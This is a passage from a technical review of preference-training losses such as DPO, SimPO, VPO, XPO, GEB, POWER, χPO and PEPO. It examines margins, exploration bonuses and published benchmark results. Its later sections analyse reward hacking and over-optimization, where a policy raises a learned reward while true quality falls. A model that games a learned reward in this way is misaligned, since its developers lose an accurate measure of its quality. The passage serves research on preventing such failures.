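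The same pattern appears in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, its responses were 7% longer than DPO's with the smaller margin and 9% longer with the larger one. On a separate set of 400 prompts, they were 6% and 7% longer. A larger margin may lengthen responses because DPO's score is a sum over tokens, and long preferred responses have more tokens over which the policy can build up the required lead. But the 8B model's responses to the HelpSteer3 prompts were not clearly longer, so the effect depends on the model and the prompts.

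Length normalization with the margin k raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 15.72% to 17.83% without making the responses shorter. Adding the learned scales raised it by another 3.8 points, to 21.62%, and shortened the responses by 13%. In a direct comparison on the 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, a reward model preferred the responses of the model with learned scales 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). Since the scales leave the margins unchanged, the largest gain in the study comes from weighting the prompts differently. The AlpacaEval comparison doesn't include a length-normalized model without a margin, so it can't show whether the margin contributed to the 21.62% win rate.

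It is also unclear whether the scales measure uncertainty. Khorasani and colleagues don't assume they do, because a pilot model can miss the margin for many reasons. They prove that length alone can affect the scales when the loss sums over tokens. If two prompts have the same average response length and the same gap per token, the one whose response lengths vary more gets the larger scale. Length normalization removes this difference. An earlier version predicted annotators' disagreement directly, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual disagreement on held-out prompts. Training with those scales still beat DPO in 56% of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts, so a gain of that size evidently doesn't require accurate estimates of disagreement.

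There are three reasons to treat the 21.62% with caution. Every model in the AlpacaEval table was trained with a single seed, so an unknown part of the results is due to chance. The confidence intervals on the HelpSteer3 comparisons account only for the choice of test prompts. When Khorasani and colleagues trained three of their earlier 1B variants with a second seed, the win rates against DPO barely changed, but the average reward advantage roughly doubled for two variants and more than tripled for the third.

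The full method also uses much more computation than DPO. Its five 8B pilot models required 1,133 updates in total, in addition to the 150 for the final model, while DPO required only the 150. Khorasani and colleagues also tuned several of the competing methods on the 1B model and didn't retune them exhaustively for the 8B model, which may partly explain why SimPO's result was below plain DPO's.

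The strength margins did somewhat better when scored by a reward model than on AlpacaEval. On the 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, fixed-margin DPO beat plain DPO 54.8% of the time with the 8B model, at almost the same average length. With the 1B model it won 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a draw.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

Tuning can easily matter more than the margin. Meng and colleagues trained SimPO on the instruct Llama with three learning rates:

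| Learning rate | LC win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% |
| 0.000001 | 53.7% | 57.4% |

The range of 15 points in the LC win rate is more than three times the largest effect of removing the margin in their ablation. The highest learning rate also cost the model about 20 points in mathematics, so a developer who tunes only for chat benchmarks would choose the setting that does the most damage elsewhere. (Gemma-2-9B was much less sensitive, with LC win rates between 71.0% and 72.4% at the three learning rates they tried.)

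In the original comparison, Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which was more careful than most earlier work. But SimPO had twelve possible combinations of two β values and six γ values, while DPO had only three β values, so SimPO had more chances of a high score by luck.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO, SimPO, IPO and five other losses on more equal terms. Every method went through the same two stages, fine-tuning on example responses and then preference training, with at least six values of β and four learning rates tried for each. The main experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. Further runs covered summarization, mathematics and Mistral-7B.

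After this tuning, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Performance depended most on whether a loss compares the two responses with each other, as DPO and SimPO do, or scores each one separately. It depended much less on whether the score uses a reference policy.

This result bounds the combined benefit of SimPO's margin, length normalization and lack of a reference model, but it doesn't isolate the margin's effect. SimPO could match DPO because the margin makes up for something SimPO loses by dropping the reference model, as the ablation on the base Mistral suggests. The margin could then be useful within SimPO without making SimPO better than a well-tuned DPO.

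### How much is left for the margin

When the loss keeps a reference policy, adding a constant margin does little or nothing to raise the LC win rate. In four comparisons with GPT-4 judges by Meng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, the margin raised the LC win rate only once, by 0.1 points. It left the LC win rate unchanged in Chittepu and colleagues' experiment and raised HyPO's by at most 1.5 points.

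The margin looks more useful in losses without a reference policy. Adding it to SimPO gained 4.7 points on one Mistral model and 1.2 on the other. The constant part of AlphaDPO's margin also helped, though far more on Llama than on Mistral. These are the strongest results for a constant margin, but the gains vary too much across models for a single estimate to summarize them well.

A lower β might have produced part of even this gain without a margin. Meng and colleagues searched only β = 2 and β = 2.5 for SimPO, so γ was the main way to control how long training kept widening a gap. On the base Mistral, with β = 2 and γ = 1.6, a pair with no lead has 1.29 times the gradient weight of a pair that leads by 0.5 nats a token. Without the margin the ratio is 1.86, but lowering β to 1 brings it back to 1.32. A SimPO run with no margin and β = 1 would therefore weight these pairs almost as the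 run with the margin does. If it also matched the win rate of 21.5%, the 4.7-point gain would be a result of the narrow search over β and not a benefit specific to the margin.

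## Left shifts and exploration bonuses in online training

Online training gives developers a reason to be optimistic, because judges will label whatever responses the policy tries next. Optimism translates into a margin that can be positive or negative, for the same reason that the pessimistic margin can, so a constant left shift does not express it, though such a shift would be very easy to add. Most practical methods put the exploration bonus in a separate term outside the sigmoid. Developers give that term one sign in offline training and the opposite sign in online training.

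### Optimism as a margin

Let b(x, y) be a bonus that is large when the data say little about a response's reward. An optimistic policy encodes r + b, where a pessimistic one encodes the reward minus a penalty, so its margin is Xiong and colleagues' with the sign reversed:

m = b(x, y_w) − b(x, y_l).

Optimism shifts the loss to the left only when the loser is the more uncertain response. When the winner is more uncertain, it shifts the loss to the right, and the policy gives the winner more probability than its record of wins justifies.

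*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this margin in a method called O-PD-DPO. The method learns from comparisons of which response is better and which has the higher cost (is more harmful, for example), and it maximizes reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The loss for reward comparisons subtracts b from each implicit reward inside the sigmoid, which gives exactly the margin above. The bonus has the opposite sign in the loss for cost comparisons, because optimism about cost means assuming that an uncertain response has a lower cost than it appears to have.

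The way O-PD-DPO collects data makes left shifts even less typical of optimism. In each round, judges compare a response from the current policy with one from a fixed baseline policy. The current policy favors uncertain responses, so its response will often have the larger bonus. In that case, the reward loss shifts right when the current policy's response wins and left when it loses. As the policy improves, its responses should win more often, and right shifts would become more common than left ones.

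Unlike a constant margin, each bonus also shrinks as judges compare the response more often. This lets Wei and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the best one within the cost limit even if the initial data don't cover good responses. Their proof uses a table with a separate entry for every combination of prompt and response, which no language model could maintain. They leave a neural network version to future work.

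In a simulation with 30 prompts and 10 possible responses to each, O-PD-DPO reached a higher objective than the offline version of the method, which never found the best responses that satisfied the cost limit. But the online version also collected 24 new pairs of each kind in each of 5,000 rounds, so the extra data may account for much of the advantage. Repeating the online run with the bonus set to zero would separate the effect of the bonus from that of the extra data. A usable version would also have to scale the bonus down a lot. With the simulation's settings, the paper's formula gives a response that is missing from the data a bonus of more than 100, although no reward can exceed 1.95.

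### One sign for offline and online training

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* avoids estimating the uncertainty of individual responses. Its method, VPO, chooses the reward function r that minimizes

(loss of r on the preference pairs) − s · α · J*(r),

where J*(r) is the highest KL-regularized reward that any policy could achieve if r were correct. The constant α is positive, and s is +1 online and −1 offline. Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, online training therefore favours those that promise a lot, and offline training favours those that promise little.

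J* depends on the overall level of reward, which comparisons can't determine, so VPO requires the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. By the DPO identity, a response's reward is its implicit reward plus β log Z(x), and J*(r) is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. Since rewards average zero under π_cal, J*(r) equals −β times the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] under π_cal. Substituting this into the objective, and dropping a constant, gives

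DPO loss + s · α · β · (average of log π(y|x) over responses from π_cal).

Training lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses online and raises it offline. Cao and colleagues' imitation term, which raises the log-probability of all recorded responses, has the same form as the offline version. The signs also match Sun and colleagues' reward shifts, which use one sign for caution on fixed data and the other for exploration. The pattern that people hoped to find in margins therefore occurs outside the sigmoid in preference training.

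Whether the term favours uncertain responses depends on π_cal. The table shows the average log-probability for two choices of π_cal in the earlier three-response example, where A leads B by 2, nobody has judged C, and the reference gives all three equal probability.

| Probability of C | π_cal writes only A and B, equally often | π_cal is the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.18 | −1.78 |
| 33% | −1.53 | −1.39 |
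| 90% | −3.43 | −2.32 |

Online VPO rewards lower values and offline VPO rewards higher ones. If π_cal generated the responses that judges have compared, the online term rewards giving C more probability and the offline term rewards giving it less, which is what optimism and pessimism respectively should do. If π_cal is the reference, the offline term rewards keeping C at the reference's share of 33%, while the online term rewards any move away from that share, including one that leaves C with almost no probability. This is more accurately described as exploration away from the calibration policy than as exploration towards uncertainty.

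The online term also has no lower bound. In the example, the gap between A and B can stay at 2 while C's probability approaches 100%, so the loss falls without limit. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards. In practice, α must be small and training short to prevent it.

Under that assumption and a linear reward model, the paper proves that online VPO's total shortfall over T rounds grows like √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/√T. The bound includes a factor of e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward parameters. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 160,000. Offline, the shortfall shrinks like one over the square root of the number of pairs, provided the data have enough coverage. Offline VPO is also pessimistic in the strict sense, since the paper shows that it picks the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function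 that still fits the data reasonably well.

### XPO and SELM

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows why online sampling alone can fail. In its example, a prompt has two responses, and the reference policy almost never writes the better one. Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, so it may never see the better response and never learn that it is better. The paper proves that, for small β, with constant probability every policy online DPO produces in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value. This bound is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

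XPO, the method from Xie and colleagues, adds α times the sum of log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the reference policy to the DPO loss. This is VPO's online term with the reference as the calibration policy. XPO also draws one response in each training pair from the current policy and the other from the reference, whereas online DPO draws both from the current policy. They report that drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring adequately when β is small, even if the reference covers good responses. The second response can come from any fixed policy instead of the reference.

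XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, the smallest number C for which a single sampling distribution could give every response at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. In the example with two responses, sampling each half the time achieves C = 2, however poor the reference policy is. The number of comparisons XPO needs to come within ε of the best policy grows in proportion to C/ε², with no factor exponential in 1/β. This improves on the VPO bound. However, the proof assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, and Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as β shrinks because the bonus makes the problem non-convex.

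The loss in Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM) is nearly the same but is derived differently. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes SELM's bonus as the amount by which the policy's reward exceeds the reward of a response from the reference. When implicit rewards replace the rewards, only one part of the bonus remains, and it lowers the log-probability of the reference's responses.

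### How a bonus and a margin treat the same pair

For a small margin, the DPO loss with a margin is approximately

−log σ(d) + m · σ(−d).

The added term depends only on the gap d, so it pushes the winner and loser by equal amounts in opposite directions. It also weakens as the policy learns the pair, since σ(−d) falls from 0.5 at d = 0 to 0.02 at d = 4. VPO's term acts on the log-probability of each calibration response separately and pushes equally hard no matter how well the policy ranks the pair.

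In practice, π_cal is often not a separate policy. According to Li and colleagues, the online implementation of VPO uses the rejected responses as its calibration sample. This changes the direction of the push. Suppose the added term is 0.1 · β · log π(y_l|x) for each pair. The table compares how this term and a left shift of 0.5 change the gradient weight that pushes the loser down.

| Current gap d | Left shift, m = −0.5 | Exploration bonus on the loser |
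|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| 4 | −0.01 | +0.10 |

On a labelled pair, the exploration bonus, which is the most common form of optimism, strengthens the push to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. This is the effect a right shift would have, whereas a left shift weakens that push.

The offline version can also widen the gap. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* suggests using the dataset's winners as the calibration sample, and raising their probability increases d. Optimism and pessimism differ in how they affect responses outside the pair. Pushing losers down frees probability that can go to untried responses, while pulling winners up takes probability away from those responses. The size of the gap is all a margin controls, and it therefore can't be used to tell whether a method is exploring.

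### Tests of VPO

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* first tests the method on small artificial problems, averaging 50 runs. With a suitable α, the optimistic version did slightly worse than training without a bonus for about the first 100 iterations and better after that, as expected from exploration.

The offline test used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and paired each correct answer with each wrong one. VPO was more accurate than DPO and IPO on two Llama 2 chat models and on Flan-T5-XL.

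In the online summarization test, a small PaLM 2 model wrote summaries of Reddit posts and a larger one judged them. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher. In direct comparisons, VPO did better at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.01.

The results on AlpacaEval 2 are less encouraging. The starting model was Zephyr-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which went through one round of DPO and then three iterations of VPO. A ranking model labelled new responses between iterations. The DPO results come from the SELM paper, and the VPO runs used the same settings. The table shows length-controlled (LC) win rates.

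| Iteration | DPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% |
| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% |

VPO leads by 2 points after the first iteration and has no lead after that. The method is supposed to help by collecting better data, but the optimistic policy doesn't generate any training responses until the second iteration, so the early lead must come from the bonus's effect on the loss or from chance. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, VPO is slightly behind after the first iteration (7.50 against 7.53) and slightly ahead after the third (7.61 against 7.46).

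### Do the bonuses really encourage exploration?

Li and colleagues argue that the theory behind these bonuses implies they have no effect on the trained policy. They start from the same quantity as VPO, the best achievable value J*(r). With a KL penalty, this equals β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. They then replace r with the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). The average becomes the sum of π over all responses, which is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the bonus disappears from the loss.

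The algebra is correct, but it discards the part of the reward that the bonus depends on. The full DPO identity includes β log Z(x), and J*(r) is the average of that term. VPO keeps the term by fixing the average reward under π_cal, so its final loss contains a bonus that doesn't cancel. The proof therefore shows that a value bonus needs some way to fix the overall level of reward, not that VPO's loss fails to explore. Li and colleagues say in their appendix that the losses of VPO, XPO and SELM remain effective as implemented because of various adaptations.

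They also object that the rejected responses VPO uses in practice don't have an average reward of zero. This isn't a problem for any fixed set of responses, because developers can shift the rewards for each prompt to make the average zero without changing the comparisons. A better objection is that the rejected responses come from a policy that the bonus keeps changing. VPO's guarantee requires π_cal to be fixed and independent of the algorithm, so it doesn't cover this implementation.

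According to the paper's abstract, existing bonuses under KL regularization push exploration towards responses that are already likely under the reference policy. The proofs support this only for divergences other than the ordinary KL penalty that DPO uses. With forward KL, for example, which swaps the two policies in the divergence, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference's responses. That average is highest when the policy equals the reference, so maximizing it pulls the policy back towards the reference. This is VPO's term with the offline sign. With the ordinary KL penalty, the bonus vanishes and doesn't pull the policy in either direction.

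Their remedy, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), starts from an explicit condition for optimism. The bonus must push harder towards a response the less often past policies generated it. That frequency is hard to compute, so they use the response's probability under the reference instead. The simplest bonus that qualifies is the average of −π(y|x) over the reference's responses. Its derivative with respect to π(y|x) is −π_ref(y|x), so it pushes down hardest on the responses that the reference generates most often. Two other versions use 1/π and arctanh(1 − π). Li and colleagues point out that the bonuses XPO and SELM implement also meet the condition.

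The reference is a sensible measure of familiarity in the first round. After several rounds, however, judges may have labelled many responses that the reference rarely generates, and GEB would still treat those as unexplored unless developers update the reference.

Li and colleagues compared the bonuses over three iterations of online training, with a reward model as the judge. All methods generated responses the same way. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out UltraFeedback prompts.

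| Bonus | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (iterative DPO) | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, −π | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.7% | 75.0% |

None of the older bonuses beats plain DPO on both models. The shared procedure draws both responses from the same model, so the XPO row shows the effect of its bonus without the sampling rule that Xie and colleagues consider important. GEB improves on DPO in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the Llama model's LC win rate was 25.7% with DPO and 28.3%, 26.1% and 24.9% with the three versions of GEB, so the benefit there depends on the version.

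It isn't clear that exploration produced these gains. GEB made the policy write more responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but the share of distinct four-word sequences in the output, a standard measure of variety, rose only from 0.842 to at most 0.845. The results also stayed stable as the bonus ranged from a hundredth to a millionth of the size of the main loss. A bonus at the lower end of that range would need an unusually large gradient to have much effect.

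The best evidence for GEB comes from an experiment on harder problems. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000, and a program checked the answers. The table shows how often the trained models solved a test problem at least once in 16 attempts.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
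|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| GEB, −π | 92.8% | 64.6% | 28.2% |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.0% | 65.8% | 29.5% |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 92.8% | 64.6% | 29.4% |

The gains are larger here than on the chat prompts, as we would expect if exploration matters most when the reference model rarely finds the right answer. But a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, which favors methods that encourage variety and is a poor measure of accuracy on a single attempt.

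The gain may simply come from GEB penalizing wrong answers more heavily than DPO does. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones, and in this experiment the rejected responses are wrong answers. Comparing GEB with DPO plus a right shift, or with DPO that gives rejected responses extra weight, would show whether the heavier penalty is enough to produce the gain.

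### When ordinary sampling is enough

Online DPO often works well without any bonus, although the example behind XPO might seem to rule this out. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* reconciles the two. It assumes Bradley-Terry judges and policies that are linear in known features, and measures how well one policy's responses cover the directions in which the best policy's responses vary. When coverage is poor, many comparisons carry little information about the best policy.

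If the first batch of comparisons is large enough to overcome the reference's poor coverage, the updated policy is closer to the best one. Its own responses then cover the best policy better, so the next batch is more informative and reduces the error further. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. An offline learner keeps sampling from the reference, so the reference's poor coverage hampers it throughout.

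Let C be the coverage penalty, R a limit on how far the best policy can lie from the reference, and ε the error developers will accept. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors, offline learning needs C/ε² comparisons, while online DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε). With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 online.

The result doesn't contradict the one behind XPO, because C can be exponentially large when the reference almost never produces the best response, and the first batch would then have to be enormous. Optimism is useful until good responses appear in the batches, after which ordinary sampling works quickly. For a chat model that already gives decent answers, a bonus may add little, which would fit the flat results on AlpacaEval 2. The difficult mathematics problems are closer to the case where exploration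 should help.

The same paper also shows that exploration doesn't require changing the loss. Half the responses come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen before training so that comparisons cover all the feature directions well. Ordinary DPO on this mixture reaches the target accuracy in two rounds, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on the reference's coverage. Computing the fixed distribution requires known features and a separate optimization for every prompt, so it isn't yet practical for language models. XPO's rule for choosing pairs and the second policy that Xiong and colleagues use to find uncertain responses also explore by selecting which responses judges see.

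### What a constant left shift would do online

A constant left shift preserves some variety. In the example where 70% of judges prefer A to B, m = −1 lowers the fitted gap from 0.85 to 0.58. If β = 0.1 and the reference model generates A and B equally often, a policy trained with plain DPO would generate B about once in 4,800 responses, and one trained with the left shift would generate it about once in 340. The judges would therefore keep seeing B, which would help if its early losses were bad luck.

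Without a margin, raising β from 0.1 to 0.145 has the same effect on this pair. Neither change accounts for how much the judges already know. An optimistic bonus for B would shrink as comparisons accumulated, whereas the constant margin would keep the policy writing B at the same rate after a million comparisons as after ten. A left shift also does not reward the policy for trying a response that has never appeared in a pair. If the reference writes the best response once in a million times, moving the policy closer to the reference will hardly help to find it.

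The experiments with VPO and GEB change a bonus and leave the constant margin at zero, so they don't test whether this modest effect is useful. A direct test would train online with m = −1, 0 and 1, tune β separately for each, and count the labels each run needs to reach the same quality. It should include some prompts for which the reference model rarely produces a good response, because a left shift could look helpful on easy prompts merely by making the policy concentrate more slowly on responses it gave high probability early in training.

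## Whether margins protect against over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when a policy keeps scoring higher on the learned reward while its true quality falls. In the simplest cases that researchers have analysed, a constant margin does not protect against this, and the methods with proven guarantees rely on other mechanisms. Pessimism is meant to prevent over-optimization, so a margin that worked as hidden pessimism should have prevented it too.

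### How sparse comparisons mislead a policy

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) describes two failures that happen when judges compare some responses too rarely. In Type I reward hacking, a bad response wins its few comparisons by luck, and the policy learns to write it. In Type II, a good response loses by luck, and the policy stops writing it, even if the starting model wrote it often.

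Their example of Type I has three responses to one prompt. A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. Almost all of the N comparisons are between A and B, and on average only one is between A and C. There is at least a 37% chance that A and C are compared exactly once. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers C in that comparison 27% of the time, so the probability that C is compared exactly once and wins is at least 10%, however large N is.

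The policies in this example can't make any response more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as another. Rashidinejad and Tian also assume that training gets A and B exactly right, which leaves only C's probability to learn.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Best available | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.58 |
| Trained after C's lucky win | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.42 |

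The proof covers DPO, IPO and SimPO. With only one vote between A and C, each loss keeps falling as C becomes more likely, so training raises C's probability as far as it can. SimPO's γ changes the value of the loss but not the direction in which it falls, and the proof holds "regardless of the value of γ". The same argument applies to DPO with any constant margin, positive or negative.

Staying close to the reference doesn't help here. The misled policy has a KL divergence of 0.08 from the reference, while the best policy has 0.12. The reference and the misled policy both make A and C equally likely, so a stronger pull towards the reference would only reinforce the mistake.

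For Type II, the good response is C, with a reward of 1, while A and B have rewards of 0. The reference policy is already the best available and writes C 58% of the time. If C loses its only comparison, training cuts its probability to 33%, and the average reward falls from 0.58 to 0.33. This happens with DPO and with SimPO for any γ. IPO also fails when its regularization is weak (τ up to 1), but when regularization is strong, its finite target limits the drop in reward. With τ = 10, the formula in the proof gives a drop of only 0.01.

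These results apply when training fits the data fully. In a short run, a right shift speeds up the damage because it gives the misleading pair more weight.

A margin based on uncertainty can protect against C's lucky win, but only if developers limit the reward estimate instead of the policy. Suppose they cap the estimated reward gap, d − m, at 1. One vote for C then gives d = 1 + m. If C has an uncertainty penalty of 3 and A has none, m is −3 and d is −2, so the policy moves away from C even though C won. A constant margin of 1 gives d = 2, which moves the policy further towards C than no margin would.

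### A remedy that barely depends on its margin

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for Type I, called POWER, looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. It also rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses, with less weight on long ones. The resulting loss uses SimPO's length-normalized score but replaces γ with

m = β(1/|y_l| − 1/|y_w|),

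and adds a term, with strength η, that raises the probability of the winning responses. The margin shifts the loss to the right when the winner is longer, the opposite of R-DPO's. It is also tiny. With β = 10, a 300-token winner and a 200-token loser, m is about 0.017.

POWER's protection against over-optimization comes from its added imitation term. All responses in the three-response example have the same length, so POWER's margin is zero, and without the imitation term it fails as SimPO does. With the term, it finds the best policy if η exceeds about 4.7/(N − 4.7), or 0.05 when N is 100. C appears among the winners only once, so imitating the winners mostly raises the probabilities of A and B at C's expense.

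That term can't solve Type II, because it also penalizes a good response that rarely appears in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore add dynamic labels, which move during training towards the value that makes the pair's gradient zero. The policy learns a common comparison before its label has moved much, but for a rare comparison the label reaches the policy's existing preference first and the update shrinks towards zero. They prove this for a simplified version of the loss that treats each pair in isolation.

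A language-model dataset where each pair appears once has no repeated comparisons to count. The implementation treats the recorded label as the full evidence for each pair, so every label drifts towards the policy's own predicted probability. A pair is then considered well covered only if training on similar pairs has already moved the policy in the same direction.

The table shows LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B, in base and instruct setups like those in the SimPO experiments.

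| Prompts and setup | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 44.2% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

Dynamic labels add 2.0 to 3.6 points in every row. Without them, POWER clearly beats SimPO in two rows and nearly ties it in the other two. Rashidinejad and Tian say the gains are larger in the base setups, where the data differ more from the starting model's output, as one would expect if the method prevents reward hacking. This is true for HelpSteer2, where the full method leads DPO by 13.0 points in the base setup and 6.3 in the instruct setup, but not for UltraFeedback, where the leads are 4.5 and 4.8.

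They also report that the full method maintained or improved mathematical ability, with a 7-point gain on school mathematics in the UltraFeedback base setup. That gain is hard to trust because all eight scores in that row of the results exactly match another method's. More importantly, none of these benchmarks separately tests responses that the data covered poorly, so the win rates show that the chat model is better, but not that reward hacking caused the difference.

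### What the methods with guarantees do differently

Theorists measure robustness to over-optimization by how well the data must cover a policy's responses. If a policy always writes a response that makes up 1% of the data, its coverage coefficient is 100. If that response makes up only a millionth of the data, the coefficient is a million. How much data a pessimistic method needs depends on the coefficient of the good policy it is meant to match. For methods such as DPO, the known guarantees depend on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could learn, because training can move the policy toward a single badly estimated response.

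Huang and colleagues, whose χ²-based penalty charges for the probability ratio itself, build that penalty into DPO by changing one function. Let z be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. DPO's implicit reward is β log z, while their method, χPO, uses

β(z + log z).

Suppose response A stays at its reference probability and response B's estimated reward is higher by 1, with β = 0.1. DPO multiplies B's reference probability by e^10, or about 22,000. Under χPO, the multiplier z must satisfy z + log z = 11, so it is only about 8.8. This smaller increase is pessimistic if the data came from the reference model, because the responses whose probabilities could grow by the largest factors are then the ones judges have rarely seen.

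A constant margin can't reproduce this effect. In the earlier example of a response C that nobody had judged, two policies gave C very different probabilities, but their DPO losses were equal for any margin. With β = 1 and before clipping, the χPO loss is about 0.03 for the policy that gives C 32% and 0.10 for the one that gives it 90%. χPO also clips the gap at a set limit, and a pair whose gap exceeds that limit has no gradient.

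Huang and colleagues also show that DPO with an imitation term can lose its guarantee when the set of possible policies isn't convex, as is the case for language models. POWER's guarantee requires the set of possible reward functions to meet a similar condition.

χPO has its own weak point, which is that the reference must resemble the source of the data. In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments, it scored 7 and 9 points below DPO in the two base setups, where other models wrote the responses. In the instruct setups it was 1.2 points ahead and level. Barla and colleagues show the problem in a small simulation. The best of three responses makes up 93% of the data, but the reference almost never writes it. χPO treats the best response as uncertain for that reason and chooses a worse one.

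Their method, PEPO, avoids this by measuring uncertainty from how much separately trained policies disagree. It splits the data into L parts and trains a policy on each, using the left-shifted loss described earlier. To generate text, it gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns it, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and another gives them 60%, 38% and 2%. Leaving out a correction for each prompt, the combined policy gives them 81%, 16% and 3%. C loses most of its probability because only one policy gives it a substantial probability. A constant margin applies equally to both policies and doesn't depend on how much they disagree.

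Barla and colleagues prove that the amount of data PEPO needs depends only on how well the data cover the good policy, even if no one knows how the data were generated. The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response. It also requires many policies. With one prompt, 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 32 policies. In a simulation with 20 responses, three policies worked best, and the language-model experiments used two to four.

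The margin in the proof differs from the one in the experiments. In the proof, the shift in effect adds two losses to a response's record. If A has won 7 of 10 comparisons with B, this lowers the fitted gap from 0.85 to 0.34, but if A has won 700 of 1,000, it lowers the gap only to 0.84. The experiments instead use a constant left shift of 0.1, which lowers the gap to 0.81 in both cases. The proof also assumes that the two win probabilities add up to one, which they don't under a constant left shift, so the guarantee doesn't cover the loss used in the experiments.

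The margin probably matters little to PEPO's results. Barla and colleagues varied it and saw no substantial difference, and they describe the minimum over the policies as the main source of pessimism. This is the most direct evidence here on whether a constant margin prevents over-optimization, but it comes from a left shift in a method that already has another safeguard.

In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell substantially, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best checkpoint, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with imitation. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each PEPO policy was trained on only a fraction of the data and so received fewer updates per pass than DPO, which may explain part of the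 stability. A single DPO policy trained on the same fraction would be a useful control.

The exact version of PEPO is also slow. It draws a response from one policy and rejects it if its probability under the others is too low, and rejections become more common as training continues. Generating and judging the benchmark responses took about 80 hours on one A100 processor. It took 1.25 hours with the approximation that Barla and colleagues used for their main results, which takes the minimum one token at a time.

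### Conservative training before online adaptation

Being cautious by staying close to the reference might even make later reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then adapted each model online on GSM8K school mathematics problems. They rewarded the models with the average score of three Qwen3-1.7B reward models and used the share of correct final answers as the true reward.

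The damage score uses the learned reward and the accuracy, each divided by its starting value. It subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio and adds up the difference over training, counting only the times when it is positive.

| β in offline training | Damage score | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

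The model with the most conservative offline training had the highest damage score. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three values can't produce a p-value that low. They have six possible orders, so a perfectly increasing one would occur by chance 17% of the time. The paper mentions no repeat runs.

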